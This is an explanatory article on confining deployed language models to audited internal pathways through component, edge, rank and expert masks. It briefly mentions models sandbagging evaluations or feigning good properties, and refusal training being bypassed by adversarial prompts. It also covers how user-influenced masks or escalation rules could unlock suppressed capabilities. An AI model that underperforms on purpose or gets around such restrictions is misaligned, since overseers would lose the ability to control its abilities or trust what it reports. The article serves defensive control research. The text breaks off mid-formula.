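# Restricting deployed AI models to audited internal pathways

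## What does it mean to restrict a model to audited internal pathways?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the network does well on its examples. Developers design the training process but do not write the procedures that the trained network follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand those procedures either. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out by examining the network's internals. Its researchers have traced some behaviours, mostly on narrow tasks in small models, to particular sets of internal parts.

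If auditors could do the same for everything a deployed model has to do, its operator could run only the parts they had examined and cut off the rest. For each behaviour the deployment needs, researchers would find the set of parts in the trained model that carries it out. Auditors would judge each set against a stated standard, and a set they approved would be called an audited pathway. The approved parts would go into a list called a mask. Whenever the model ran, software would use the mask to replace the signals from every unlisted part with values that carry no information about the current input. The trained weights would not change. The operator would directly gain assurance about which parts influenced an answer, but not about the answer itself.

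### The model as a graph

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the model, from the input tokens to a score for every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that shows where one could cut it. The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of that token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds the result of its computation back in.

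Attention heads and neurons do the computing. An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. Neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into scores, called logits, for the possible next tokens.

An attention layer adds the output of each head to its input x, so the vector that leaves is x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …. Software can therefore remove or replace one head's term without changing the others in that layer. A later part of the model also receives the sum of everything written before it, however many layers back. Elhage and colleagues quantify this connection by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one. The product, which they call virtual weights, gives the extent to which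 the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

A forward pass is a graph. Its nodes are the components that software can cut separately, such as heads and neurons, and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. There are many edges because they can skip layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Those 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and connections involving neurons add more edges. Cutting an edge is more selective than cutting a node, because a head can lose its influence on one later component while still feeding another.

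A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour.

### One known circuit, and how to test it

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit in GPT-2 small for a simple grammatical task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and on sentences of this type it scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that John appears twice. Others pass this information to a last group, the name movers, in a form that steers them away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

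To test whether these heads are enough, Wang and colleagues removed all the others, a technique called ablation, and measured how well the model still performed. One version, zero ablation, sets a component's output to zero. This is crude because later components may depend on its average output as a fixed offset, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. They instead used mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a head is passing on a name, but not which name. Researchers can also replace a component's output with the value it took on another chosen input, and can do so along selected edges only.

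Mean ablation would be harder for the operator of a deployed model to apply. Wang and colleagues computed the substitute values by averaging over sentences built on the same template, so that the grammar stayed constant. They could do this because they had written the templates. An operator would have to choose the substitute values without knowing how users' sentences will be structured.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three measures. In these measures, F is the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, M is the whole model, and C is the circuit running alone.

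Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's score, F(C), comes to the whole model's score, F(M). The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. To pass the test for completeness, removing any subset K of the circuit from the circuit and from the whole model should leave similar scores. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the job, and a researcher finds only one. The researcher's account is perfectly faithful but wrong, because it implies that the model would fail without that circuit, when the other would still do the job. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they removed all the name movers, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads, known as backup components, took over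 the copying. They added eight of these to the circuit, but a targeted search still found subsets K for which the circuit's and model's scores differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original score.

Minimality requires that, for each component in the circuit, there is some condition under which removing it makes a real difference, such as when its near-duplicates are absent. All 26 heads met this requirement, some with effects of about 1% of the original score.

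Faithfulness is the easiest of the three criteria to satisfy and the least informative. A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit.

Wang and colleagues define running the circuit C as running the model with everything outside C knocked out, which makes their experiment very close to the proposal. An operator who enforced a mask would do the same thing when processing users' requests instead of test sentences. But their 26 heads would not work as a mask. They intervened only on attention heads and left every MLP layer running, and GPT-2 small cannot perform the task at all when every MLP layer after the first is removed. An operator who enforced the list as it stands would have to either admit thousands of unexamined neurons or lose the behaviour.

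### Why one component may have many functions

Auditors can approve a component for a single function only if it has no others, and components often have several. Networks appear to represent features, meaning properties of the input such as "is written in French", as directions in the space of a layer's outputs. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when a network represents more features than that, some directions overlap. This is called superposition. An active feature then looks like faint activity in the features it overlaps with, and a network can tolerate this interference when most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all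 five were always active, but stored more than two, with some overlap, when they were rarely active.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they lie at an angle to the neurons, so a network without superposition could still be hard to audit neuron by neuron. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) cites work that decomposed one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Attention heads are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

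A mask that keeps a neuron for its approved function also keeps whatever else the neuron does, and a mask that cuts a neuron to remove a hazardous function also removes its harmless ones. Interference also makes the effect of any cut harder to predict, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this among the field's fundamental difficulties. Auditors could use features as their units instead, but they would then depend on estimates of what the features are, and Shi and colleagues warn that a feature people can describe well in words may not be one the network uses.

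### Allowlist and denylist

The proposal is to write the mask as an allowlist, so that only approved parts of the model run. An operator could instead write it as a denylist, in which case the software would cut only the parts that someone has named as harmful.

The argument for this kind of restriction is old. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing systems that control access to stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and two of them apply here. The principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident, and when someone suspects misuse of a privilege, only the programs that hold it need an audit. The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a 1965 suggestion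 by E. Glaser, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. The designers of any large system will think too little about some of the objects in it, and it is safer if those objects are inaccessible by default.

They add that an error in a permission scheme tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas an error in an exclusion scheme tends to let something through, perhaps for years.

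The same asymmetry applies to circuits, so the effect of an incomplete circuit depends on which kind of list it is on. Suppose researchers map a circuit but miss a backup component. If the circuit is on an allowlist, the software cuts the missed component along with everything else unlisted, and the model may do its approved task a little worse. If the circuit is on a denylist because it does something dangerous, the missed component keeps running and may continue the dangerous behavior. Surplus components have the opposite effect, since an allowlist lets them run without a reason. Minimality is therefore a security property in a mask, whereas in an explanation it is a matter of tidiness.

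The analogy is weaker in two places. Saltzer and Schroeder assume that stored information divides into mutually exclusive partitions, each protected separately, but a network's functions often do not divide that way because of superposition. They also rely on refusals being noticeable. A computer that denies access to a file returns an error, whereas a language model missing a component returns fluent text that may be slightly wrong, so an operator has to run tests to find an allowlist's failures.

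Others have applied least privilege to AI models at different levels. In an MIT master's thesis, Hernandez (2025) has developers specify the knowledge and capabilities a system should retain and restricts all others by default, arguing that nobody can anticipate every attack or unwanted capability. An allowlist of components would be more literal than this allowlist of abilities, but harder to write, because developers would need to know which components the abilities use. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's privilege as the internal computation it can reach during a forward pass, but its method limits the amount of computation without anyone first examining it.

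### How this differs from existing controls

Most controls that developers put on language models still let the unwanted computation run. An output filter, for example, acts on the model's results. *GUARD* (2025) describes a filter that works during generation. A classifier checks the prompt for forbidden subjects, and the system then penalises or blocks candidate tokens that would reveal them. The model still computes the forbidden continuation, and the protection depends on how well the classifier and the matching rules work.

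Refusal training changes a model's weights to make it more likely to decline certain requests, but it does not reliably remove what the model would need to comply. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, who study how to keep models within their intended scope, write that people can often manipulate models fine-tuned this way into recovering harmful knowledge from their original training, and that adversarial prompts get past the refusals.

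Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal signals at some layer during the forward pass, to push the output towards or away from a trait. Like masking, it intervenes while the model runs, but every component stays active and processes the altered signal. Rauba and colleagues object that alignment training, output filtering and steering all leave the unwanted computations encoded in the weights, where some prompt or chance in sampling can still trigger them.

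Unlearning changes a model's weights to remove the influence of selected training data. This is difficult because the model doesn't store that data as a separate record that can be deleted. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) explains that training entangles the data across many parameters, that strong pressure to forget can make the model less useful in general, and that apparent forgetting may only hide the information.

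A mask also leaves the hazardous weights intact in storage, so anyone who can run the model without the mask can use the whole model. Its advantage over unlearning is that the operator can state exactly which parts of the model did not contribute to an answer, provided that the operator, and not the user, controls the software that applies the mask.

### What the restriction might protect against

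The most familiar danger is a user who misuses a known capability. Rauba and colleagues open with a finding from a red-team study of biological attacks, in which a language model gave simple instructions for cultivating the bacterium that causes plague. An operator whose customers want help with invoices could leave the pathways behind that capability off the mask. A denylist could also work, since researchers can name the capability and test for it. Both policies are harder to apply when a harmful capability shares components with a legitimate one, as microbiology for weapons presumably does with microbiology for medicine.

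A denylist cannot target hidden behaviour, because nobody knows what to list. Sharkey and colleagues observe that testing a model only by its inputs and outputs may not reveal every dangerous behaviour. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on an evaluation, and some training methods may reward models for feigning good properties in order to pass. An allowlist cuts every component that no auditor approved, so it blocks any behaviour that depends on those components, even if nobody has discovered it. This seems to me the best reason to want an allowlist, but it would not stop hidden behaviour that runs through approved components.

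The restriction helps less against behaviour that nobody planned or concealed, which appears when an input differs from anything the auditors tried. Cutting the unexamined parts leaves less machinery that can react unexpectedly, but approved parts can behave unexpectedly too. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on their own example. Knowing that the circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, they added a sentence in which the other name also appeared a second time. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. Adding a sentence that repeated the first name instead did no harm, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

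They knew where to look because they had studied the circuit, which supports the case for auditing, although they concede that enough effort would have turned up the same examples without that study. They also found that some of the heads were attending to the extra name, a pattern that did not appear in any of the sentences they had based their analysis on. An auditor working from those sentences could have approved these heads in good faith without seeing this pattern.

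## How can a forward pass be confined to chosen pathways?

Once auditors have approved a set of parts, the operator needs software that stops every other part from affecting the output. The software can intervene on a component's output, a single connection or the stored weights. In models that route each input through only some of their parts, it can also intervene on the routing. These methods differ in how small a part of the model they can target and how much compute they need.

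### Masking components

The simplest method gives each component a switch m, set to 1 if the component is on the allowlist and 0 otherwise. The component's contribution to the residual stream changes from h(x) to m·h(x) + (1 − m)·c, where c is a substitute value. This adds almost no compute to a forward pass, and the operator can change the switches between requests. However, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that every later component receives the substitute, so switching off one component alters many pathways and may have unintended side effects.

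The choice of c matters even in a tiny network. Suppose component A computes 2x, component B computes x + 1, the output is y = A + 3B, and x is always 0 or 2. The operator approves A and cuts B.

| What replaces B | Value used | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full network) | 1 or 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B's average | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| B's value at x = 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

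All three cuts leave an output of 2x plus a constant, so x no longer affects the output through B. They restrict the model equally but do different amounts of damage. Setting B to zero also removes the fixed amount that B adds for every input. Using B's average keeps the average output correct, at 8, but makes the output wrong for each input. Using B's value from x = 0 gives the correct output at x = 0 and an output 6 too low at x = 2.

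Real circuits are sensitive to the same choice. Miller and colleagues retested the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87% of the model's performance in the original test. The circuit scored lower when they replaced the average values with values from individual sentences, and also when they cut the other heads at every token position instead of only the positions the circuit's discoverers had specified. An operator would have to cut at every position, because users' requests don't follow a template.

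Which parts belong on the list can depend on the substitute value. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection can stay off the list if its signal is replaced with the value from another input, since nothing changes, but it has to be on the list if the replacement is zero, which destroys the position information. Auditors and operators therefore need to agree on the substitute values, and an approved mask should include them.

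If a component were irrelevant, replacing its value with any other value it normally takes would not affect the result. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this condition was much harder to meet than a test that substitutes the component's average value.

Researchers often take substitutes from a corrupted copy of the input, such as the same sentence with different names. This would be a poor choice for an operator, because nobody writes a corrupted copy of each user's request. If software generated one, the unapproved parts would process a near-copy of the request and pass their results into the answer. A constant fixed in advance avoids both problems. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes constants optimised to do as little damage as possible. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses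 one learned constant vector for each component wherever that component's output is cut. Learned constants seem the best fit for deployment, provided that the data used to learn them resemble the requests that users will send.

### Masking edges

An operator may want a component to influence one later component but not another. In a transformer this is expensive, because all the heads in a layer read the same running total from the residual stream. If the software cuts the connection from component j to component i but keeps the one from j to k, then i and k need different totals. The software has to store every earlier output separately and build a sum for each reader:

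input to i = Σⱼ [ mⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − mⱼᵢ) · cⱼ ]

Here yⱼ is the output of component j, cⱼ is its substitute, and mⱼᵢ is the switch for the connection from j to i.

GPT-2 small has 157 separate outputs: the initial encoding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. An ordinary forward pass adds each output to the residual stream once. But each head reads the stream through three inputs, called the query, key and value, which determine which tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. Counting those inputs separately gives 32,491 edges, each with its own term to add for every token. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues counted 3,872,820 edges in the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama-13B and used 32 high-end H100 GPUs to search for circuits in it.

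Running a finished mask could take far less computation than searching for one. If the substitutes are constants, the software can add up the constants for all of a reader's cut edges in advance and process only the edges that remain. One circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found for evaluating logical expressions has 1,041 edges, and a mask for a real product would need many more. *How To Do Patching Fast* describes how to apply a separate mask for each reader as one GPU operation, which also saves time.

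Even an edge mask can let information take unapproved routes. Suppose auditors approve the route P→Q→R and the route S→Q→T. A mask that keeps those four edges also permits P→Q→T, which nobody approved. To block it, the software would have to run Q twice with different inputs. Miller and colleagues describe a version of the transformer that separates every path in this way, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

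### Deleting weights

If a deployment will never need the barred parts, the operator can delete them. To delete a neuron from an MLP layer, the operator removes its rows from the matrices that read from the residual stream and its column from the matrix that writes to it. The smaller matrices run faster on any hardware, as Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) note in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*. Deleting a neuron has the same effect as setting its activation to zero. The operator can reproduce the effect of any other constant activation by adding a fixed vector to the layer's output.

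Deleting the barred parts, unlike masking them, also keeps them from anyone who steals the deployed weights or switches off the masking software. But the operator needs a separate copy of the model for every list, and has to go back to the original weights to undo a mistake.

The operator can also set individual weights to zero, which allows a finer-grained restriction but rarely makes the model faster. GPUs are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes how poorly they handle matrices with scattered zeros. One system it covers loads the weights in compressed form, then rebuilds dense blocks before multiplying. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a speedup only with a special storage format and a purpose-built GPU program. The same problem makes weight-sparse models, which developers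 train with few connections from the start, less efficient. Zeroed weights still restrict the model just as well when its speed doesn't change, so they are enough for an operator who wants only the restriction.

Deleting weights generally cannot cut a single edge between two attention heads. A head's input weights act on the sum of all earlier outputs, so changing them affects what the head receives from every earlier component.

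### Limiting the rank of weight matrices

Rauba and colleagues limit how much each weight matrix can do, without selecting particular components. Their nested least-privilege networks replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, B and A, and then use only part of that product:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here bᵢ is the i-th column of B and aᵢ is the i-th row of A. Each term computes one weighted sum of the inputs and scales one output direction by the result. The privilege setting g determines how much computation the model can use by capping the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Every computation available at one setting remains available at higher ones, and the highest setting restores the full model.

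The design has three components. A monitor collects signals about a request, which could include the prompt, the user's role or a risk rating. An allocator turns those signals into a value of g. An enforcer then replaces W with W(g) in every modified layer.

A trained model does not tolerate this treatment without preparation. When Rauba and colleagues split the original matrices with a standard factorisation and dropped the later terms, performance collapsed well before the rank was low. They therefore fine-tune the factors. Each training step evaluates the model at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank g, and minimises

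L = e^(−s_max) · L(max) + s_max + e^(−s_g) · L(g) + s_g

L(g) is the usual penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, measured at rank g. The s values are learned numbers, one per rank, that balance the two penalties. Raising s reduces a penalty's weight, and the added s term stops training from lowering the loss just by making s large.

Rauba and colleagues tested the method on small open models, including Pythia-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, using three tasks: checking whether brackets balance, comparing the lengths of two strings, and finding a short string inside a longer one. They compared five policies for setting the rank. One always uses the highest rank, one always uses the lowest, and one uses a single rank chosen on validation data. The other two start at the lowest rank and, when the model is uncertain, either raise it step by step or jump straight to full rank. The table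 gives accuracy, with the average rank in brackets.

| Model and task | Full rank | Lowest rank | One calibrated rank | Step by step | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, brackets | 99% (2,048) | 87% (128) | 91% (469) | 90% (240) | 90% (315) |
| Pythia, length | 99% (2,048) | 96% (128) | 96% (128) | 96% (128) | 96% (128) |
| Pythia, substring | 100% (2,048) | 76% (128) | 92% (597) | 89% (291) | 90% (859) |
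| Qwen, brackets | 99% (896) | 92% (56) | 93% (75) | 94% (73) | 94% (103) |
| Qwen, length | 99% (896) | 71% (56) | 92% (485) | 90% (223) | 90% (385) |
| Qwen, substring | 100% (896) | 78% (56) | 93% (299) | 90% (178) | 90% (353) |

As the rank was lowered, the models failed on hard examples first and still got most easy ones right, which is why escalation saves so much. The rank a task needs also depends on the model. At a sixteenth of full rank, Pythia still compared lengths with 96% accuracy, but Qwen's accuracy was only 71%.

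They also tried to suppress particular subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Lowering the rank of one matrix in one layer usually had little effect on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but a few such changes lowered scores in specific subjects. An automated search then found combinations of these changes that lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, while largely preserving scores in other subjects. The search used only test scores and didn't require knowing what the suppressed directions computed.

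Another experiment tested whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it. The researchers told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of answering the bracket question, then trained a simple classifier (a probe) to read the answer from the model's final layer. At ranks of 512 and above the probe usually succeeded, so the model was still computing the answer. At ranks of 64 and below it did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the ability was removed, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed at those ranks, and a more powerful probe might have found the answer.

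Rauba and colleagues warn that such controls are "not standalone guarantees for safety", because adaptive prompts or further fine-tuning may recover suppressed capabilities. They also argue that repeated querying cannot recover a capability unless the system grants more privilege. The warning is safer to rely on, because a prompt that cannot make the model use a deleted direction may still elicit the same answer through the remaining directions.

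A rank limit also leaves the remaining computation unaudited. Rauba and colleagues do not assume that a given rank corresponds to a given capability. The fine-tuning also changes the weights, so auditors would have to examine the model after the conversion.

### Barring experts

Mixture-of-experts models already run only some of their parts for each token. An expert layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router gives each expert i a score zᵢ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(zᵢ) by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all experts j. The layer runs the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their weighted outputs.

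*Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Koo, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) bars an expert by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its probability is then exactly zero, so the router cannot choose it. Each layer must keep at least k experts, where k is the number the router chooses per token. Experts must be barred before the router chooses, because barring one it had already chosen would leave an empty slot.

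A smaller penalty would not be a restriction, because it makes an expert less likely to run without ruling it out. Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) also tried subtracting 2 or 5 from the scores in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*. For full exclusion, they count how often the router selected a barred expert and accept a run only if the count is zero. An operator could log the same count for every request as direct evidence that the mask worked.

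A count of zero doesn't show that the model still works well. Sharma and colleagues barred 30% of the experts in every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The run passed the check, but only 150 of 300 code translations matched or nearly matched the full model's. When they barred half of the experts in only the last five layers, 250 did.

The operator also has to decide how to weight the remaining experts, and a mistake can ruin the model. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, disabled half of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 9.00 for the intact model, 17.21 when the remaining experts' weights were left alone, and 258,621.64 when the software rescaled those weights to sum to one.

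This is because the model's weights summed to less than one during training. If two surviving experts have weights of 0.15 and 0.05, rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.75 and 0.25, which makes the experts' output five times too strong relative to the rest of the residual stream. Qwen3's weights did sum to one during training, and it performed worst when the surviving weights were not rescaled, with a perplexity of 112 against about 11 for the alternatives. The software should therefore follow the rule that the model used in training.

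A system that blocks unapproved experts can either fill their slots or leave them empty. Koo and colleagues let the router fill them with the next-best approved experts, so an expert may receive tokens unlike those on which auditors examined it. Leaving the slots empty avoids this, but neither option is reliably better for quality. Cheng and colleagues found that empty slots gave lower perplexity than filled ones in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but higher perplexity in OLMoE.

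An expert mask also restricts only part of the model, because the attention layers still run, as do any experts applied to every token. Barring an expert removes a hazardous capability only if the capability is concentrated in that expert, which usually requires special training.

### One mask for everyone or one per request

A mask chosen for each request can be much smaller than a fixed mask, which has to keep everything that any permitted request might need. Koo and colleagues trained a predictor, built on a language model with half a billion parameters, to read the instructions and the task and list the experts to keep. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, in workflows where several AI agents with different roles share one model. The full model averaged 82.2% on six benchmarks. With 64 experts per layer, it averaged 75.9% using the predictor's masks and 54.0%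 using the best fixed mask. With 32 experts per layer, the averages were 63.4% and 6.7%.

The security drawback is that the operator must also trust the predictor, which is itself an unexamined neural network. A barred expert can never run under a fixed mask, but with predicted masks any expert might run for some prompt, and the user writes part of the prompt. Auditors could not check every mask the predictor might produce, since there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 experts from 128 in a single layer. The allocator of Rauba and colleagues raises the same concern, because it worked from the prompt alone in their experiments.

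The operator could limit this trust by choosing from a small set of audited masks based on something the user cannot change by rewording a prompt, such as account permissions. The operator could also let the predictor only narrow a fixed allowlist. The software would then run an expert only if it was on the allowlist and the predictor had selected it, so a bad prediction could make the answer worse but could not cause an unapproved expert to run.

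Per-request masks also complicate serving. Operators process requests in batches to use GPUs efficiently, and a mask saves computation only if the whole batch shares it. Kim and colleagues found that one existing method, which picks neurons by how active they are, lost between 58 and 68 percentage points of average accuracy on reasoning tasks when requests shared a mask. Much of the loss came from a cutoff that its designers had calibrated on single requests. Kim and colleagues' own method keeps a fixed number of neurons and updates the selection as the model generates text. It scored 39.7 points higher on one 7-billion-parameter model with four requests per batch.

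Sharing routes across a batch would be a worse fault in an access control, because every request in the batch could use a route approved for one customer. Koo and colleagues group requests that use the same mask, and they estimate that swapping experts in and out of memory adds about 1% to running time. An operator who does not need the speed gain can more simply compute every neuron for the whole batch, then replace the barred outputs separately for each request.

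### When a request needs a barred route

Some legitimate requests will need a part that the mask has cut, and the system should detect this before deciding what to do. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software could compute the router's probabilities before applying the mask and add up those assigned to barred experts. A high total would mean that much of the usual computation is missing. Other models have no router, so the operator would have to look for signs of damage in the output. Severe damage is easy to see. Koo and colleagues found that badly chosen masks made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Milder damage can affect some tasks more than others. With half of its experts disabled, OLMoE scored 24% on a broad four-option knowledge test, no better than guessing, but 58% on a set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%.

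If the operator adds no rule for these cases, the model gives a worse answer. That may be acceptable where someone will test the result, as with code, but it is risky where the user cannot tell that the answer is worse. Refusing is safer and makes the failure visible, but it turns away some requests that the model could have handled.

Escalating to a broader mask preserves usefulness, but it should depend on whether the user has permission, and the broader mask should have passed its own audit. The escalation policies of Rauba and colleagues instead raise the rank when the model's most likely answer has too low a probability. That rule is sensible for saving computation, but it would control access badly. A request for a suppressed capability leaves a restricted model uncertain, so the rule would tend to grant the capability to anyone who asked for it.

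Returning to the narrower mask after an escalation also takes care. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them when it processes later ones. Results stored during the escalation contain the effects of parts that the narrower mask bars, so the operator would have to discard them and recompute the conversation under that mask. The conversation would still include any text the model wrote during the escalation.

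## How well does an ordinary model run on its circuits alone?

Software can enforce any mask, but a mask is useful only if the model still does its job under it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who cut a model down to a circuit to explain one behaviour, then scored the reduced model to check that they had found the right parts. On a single narrow task, a reduced model can score nearly as well as the original with fewer than one in a thousand connections left. That score is weak evidence of the model's general ability, which researchers have measured less often.

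### Searching for a circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues found the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest step, deciding which connections matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour and a matching set of corrupted prompts that do not. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The corrupted versions of such sentences don't rule out any number.

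ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the signal on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the model's predictions move. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

D(G‖H) = Σ p_G(y) · log( p_G(y) / p_H(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token y, p_G(y) is the probability that the full model gives to y, and p_H(y) is the probability that the reduced model gives to it. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. If cutting an edge raises it by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays cut. Otherwise ACDC restores the edge and moves on to the next one.

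On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the earlier circuit.

The result depends heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced signals with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from corrupted prompts. They also ran ACDC and two rival methods on a control network that lacked the trained ability. Under some settings, the rivals still found subsets of that network that scored well, which suggests that they can find circuits that do not exist.

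ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. In the name-copying task, some heads lower the score of the correct name. When Conmy and colleagues set ACDC to preserve the score difference between the right and wrong names, it left these heads out, because removing them doesn't reduce that difference. When they used the KL divergence instead, ACDC found the heads only at very small thresholds. Such omissions leave an explanation incomplete. They could also make an allowlist hazardous, because a search that rewards giving an answer might likewise drop a component that holds the model back from giving it.

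Conmy and colleagues chose clearly defined behaviours because they thought accounting for everything a language model does was intractable. An operator needs a mask for a whole job, which may involve thousands of such behaviours.

### Cutting a 13-billion-parameter model to 1,041 edges

ACDC tests every edge separately, so it becomes very slow on large models. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, adjusts all the edges together. It gives each edge a switch that can take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, which blends the normal signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt. Training changes only the switches, not the model's weights, to keep the reduced model's predictions close to the full model's while a penalty pushes most of the switches towards zero. At the end the software rounds each switch to 0 or 1.

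On a version of the name-copying task with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues cut 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges using 200 examples. Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25 in about a seventh of the time that ACDC took to reach 0.92. ACDC's circuit did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give 0.69. Bhaskar and colleagues also scored their circuits on examples that the search had not used, whereas earlier work had usually scored a circuit on the same examples that produced it.

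They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and False", each containing three to six True or False values. They searched for one circuit using prompts that explained the task and another using prompts that gave three solved examples. The table gives each circuit's accuracy on both kinds of prompt.

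| What runs | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit used less than 0.04% of the full model's edges and came within three percentage points of its accuracy on the kind of prompt that produced the circuit. But the accuracies understate how much the model's behaviour changed. When the prompt included instructions, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the problems. If every answer was True or False, the full model was right and the circuit wrong on about 6% of the problems, and the reverse was true on about 4%.

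The number of edges also understates how much computation remains. In this graph an MLP layer is a single component, so one edge in and one edge out keep thousands of neurons running. No one had audited the 1,041 edges, either. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region of the circuit by hand and said that fully interpreting the circuit was still challenging. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the full model computes them.

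An operator who wanted to allow both kinds of prompt would keep every edge in either circuit, 1,852 in total. That is still under 0.05% of the model's edges, but allowing a second way of asking the same question makes the set 78% larger than the first circuit. For deployment, the size of any one circuit matters less than how fast the mask grows as an operator adds new tasks, but Bhaskar and colleagues' case study covers only one task.

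### Switching off what people judged irrelevant

ACDC and Edge Pruning choose parts by their effect on a score, without anyone approving them. The closest precedent for human approval is SHIFT, a method Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) present in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They corrected a flawed classifier by reading through its internal features and switching off those that should not have influenced its decision.

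The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues split the model's internal signals into features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a signal x from a few entries in a long dictionary of directions:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

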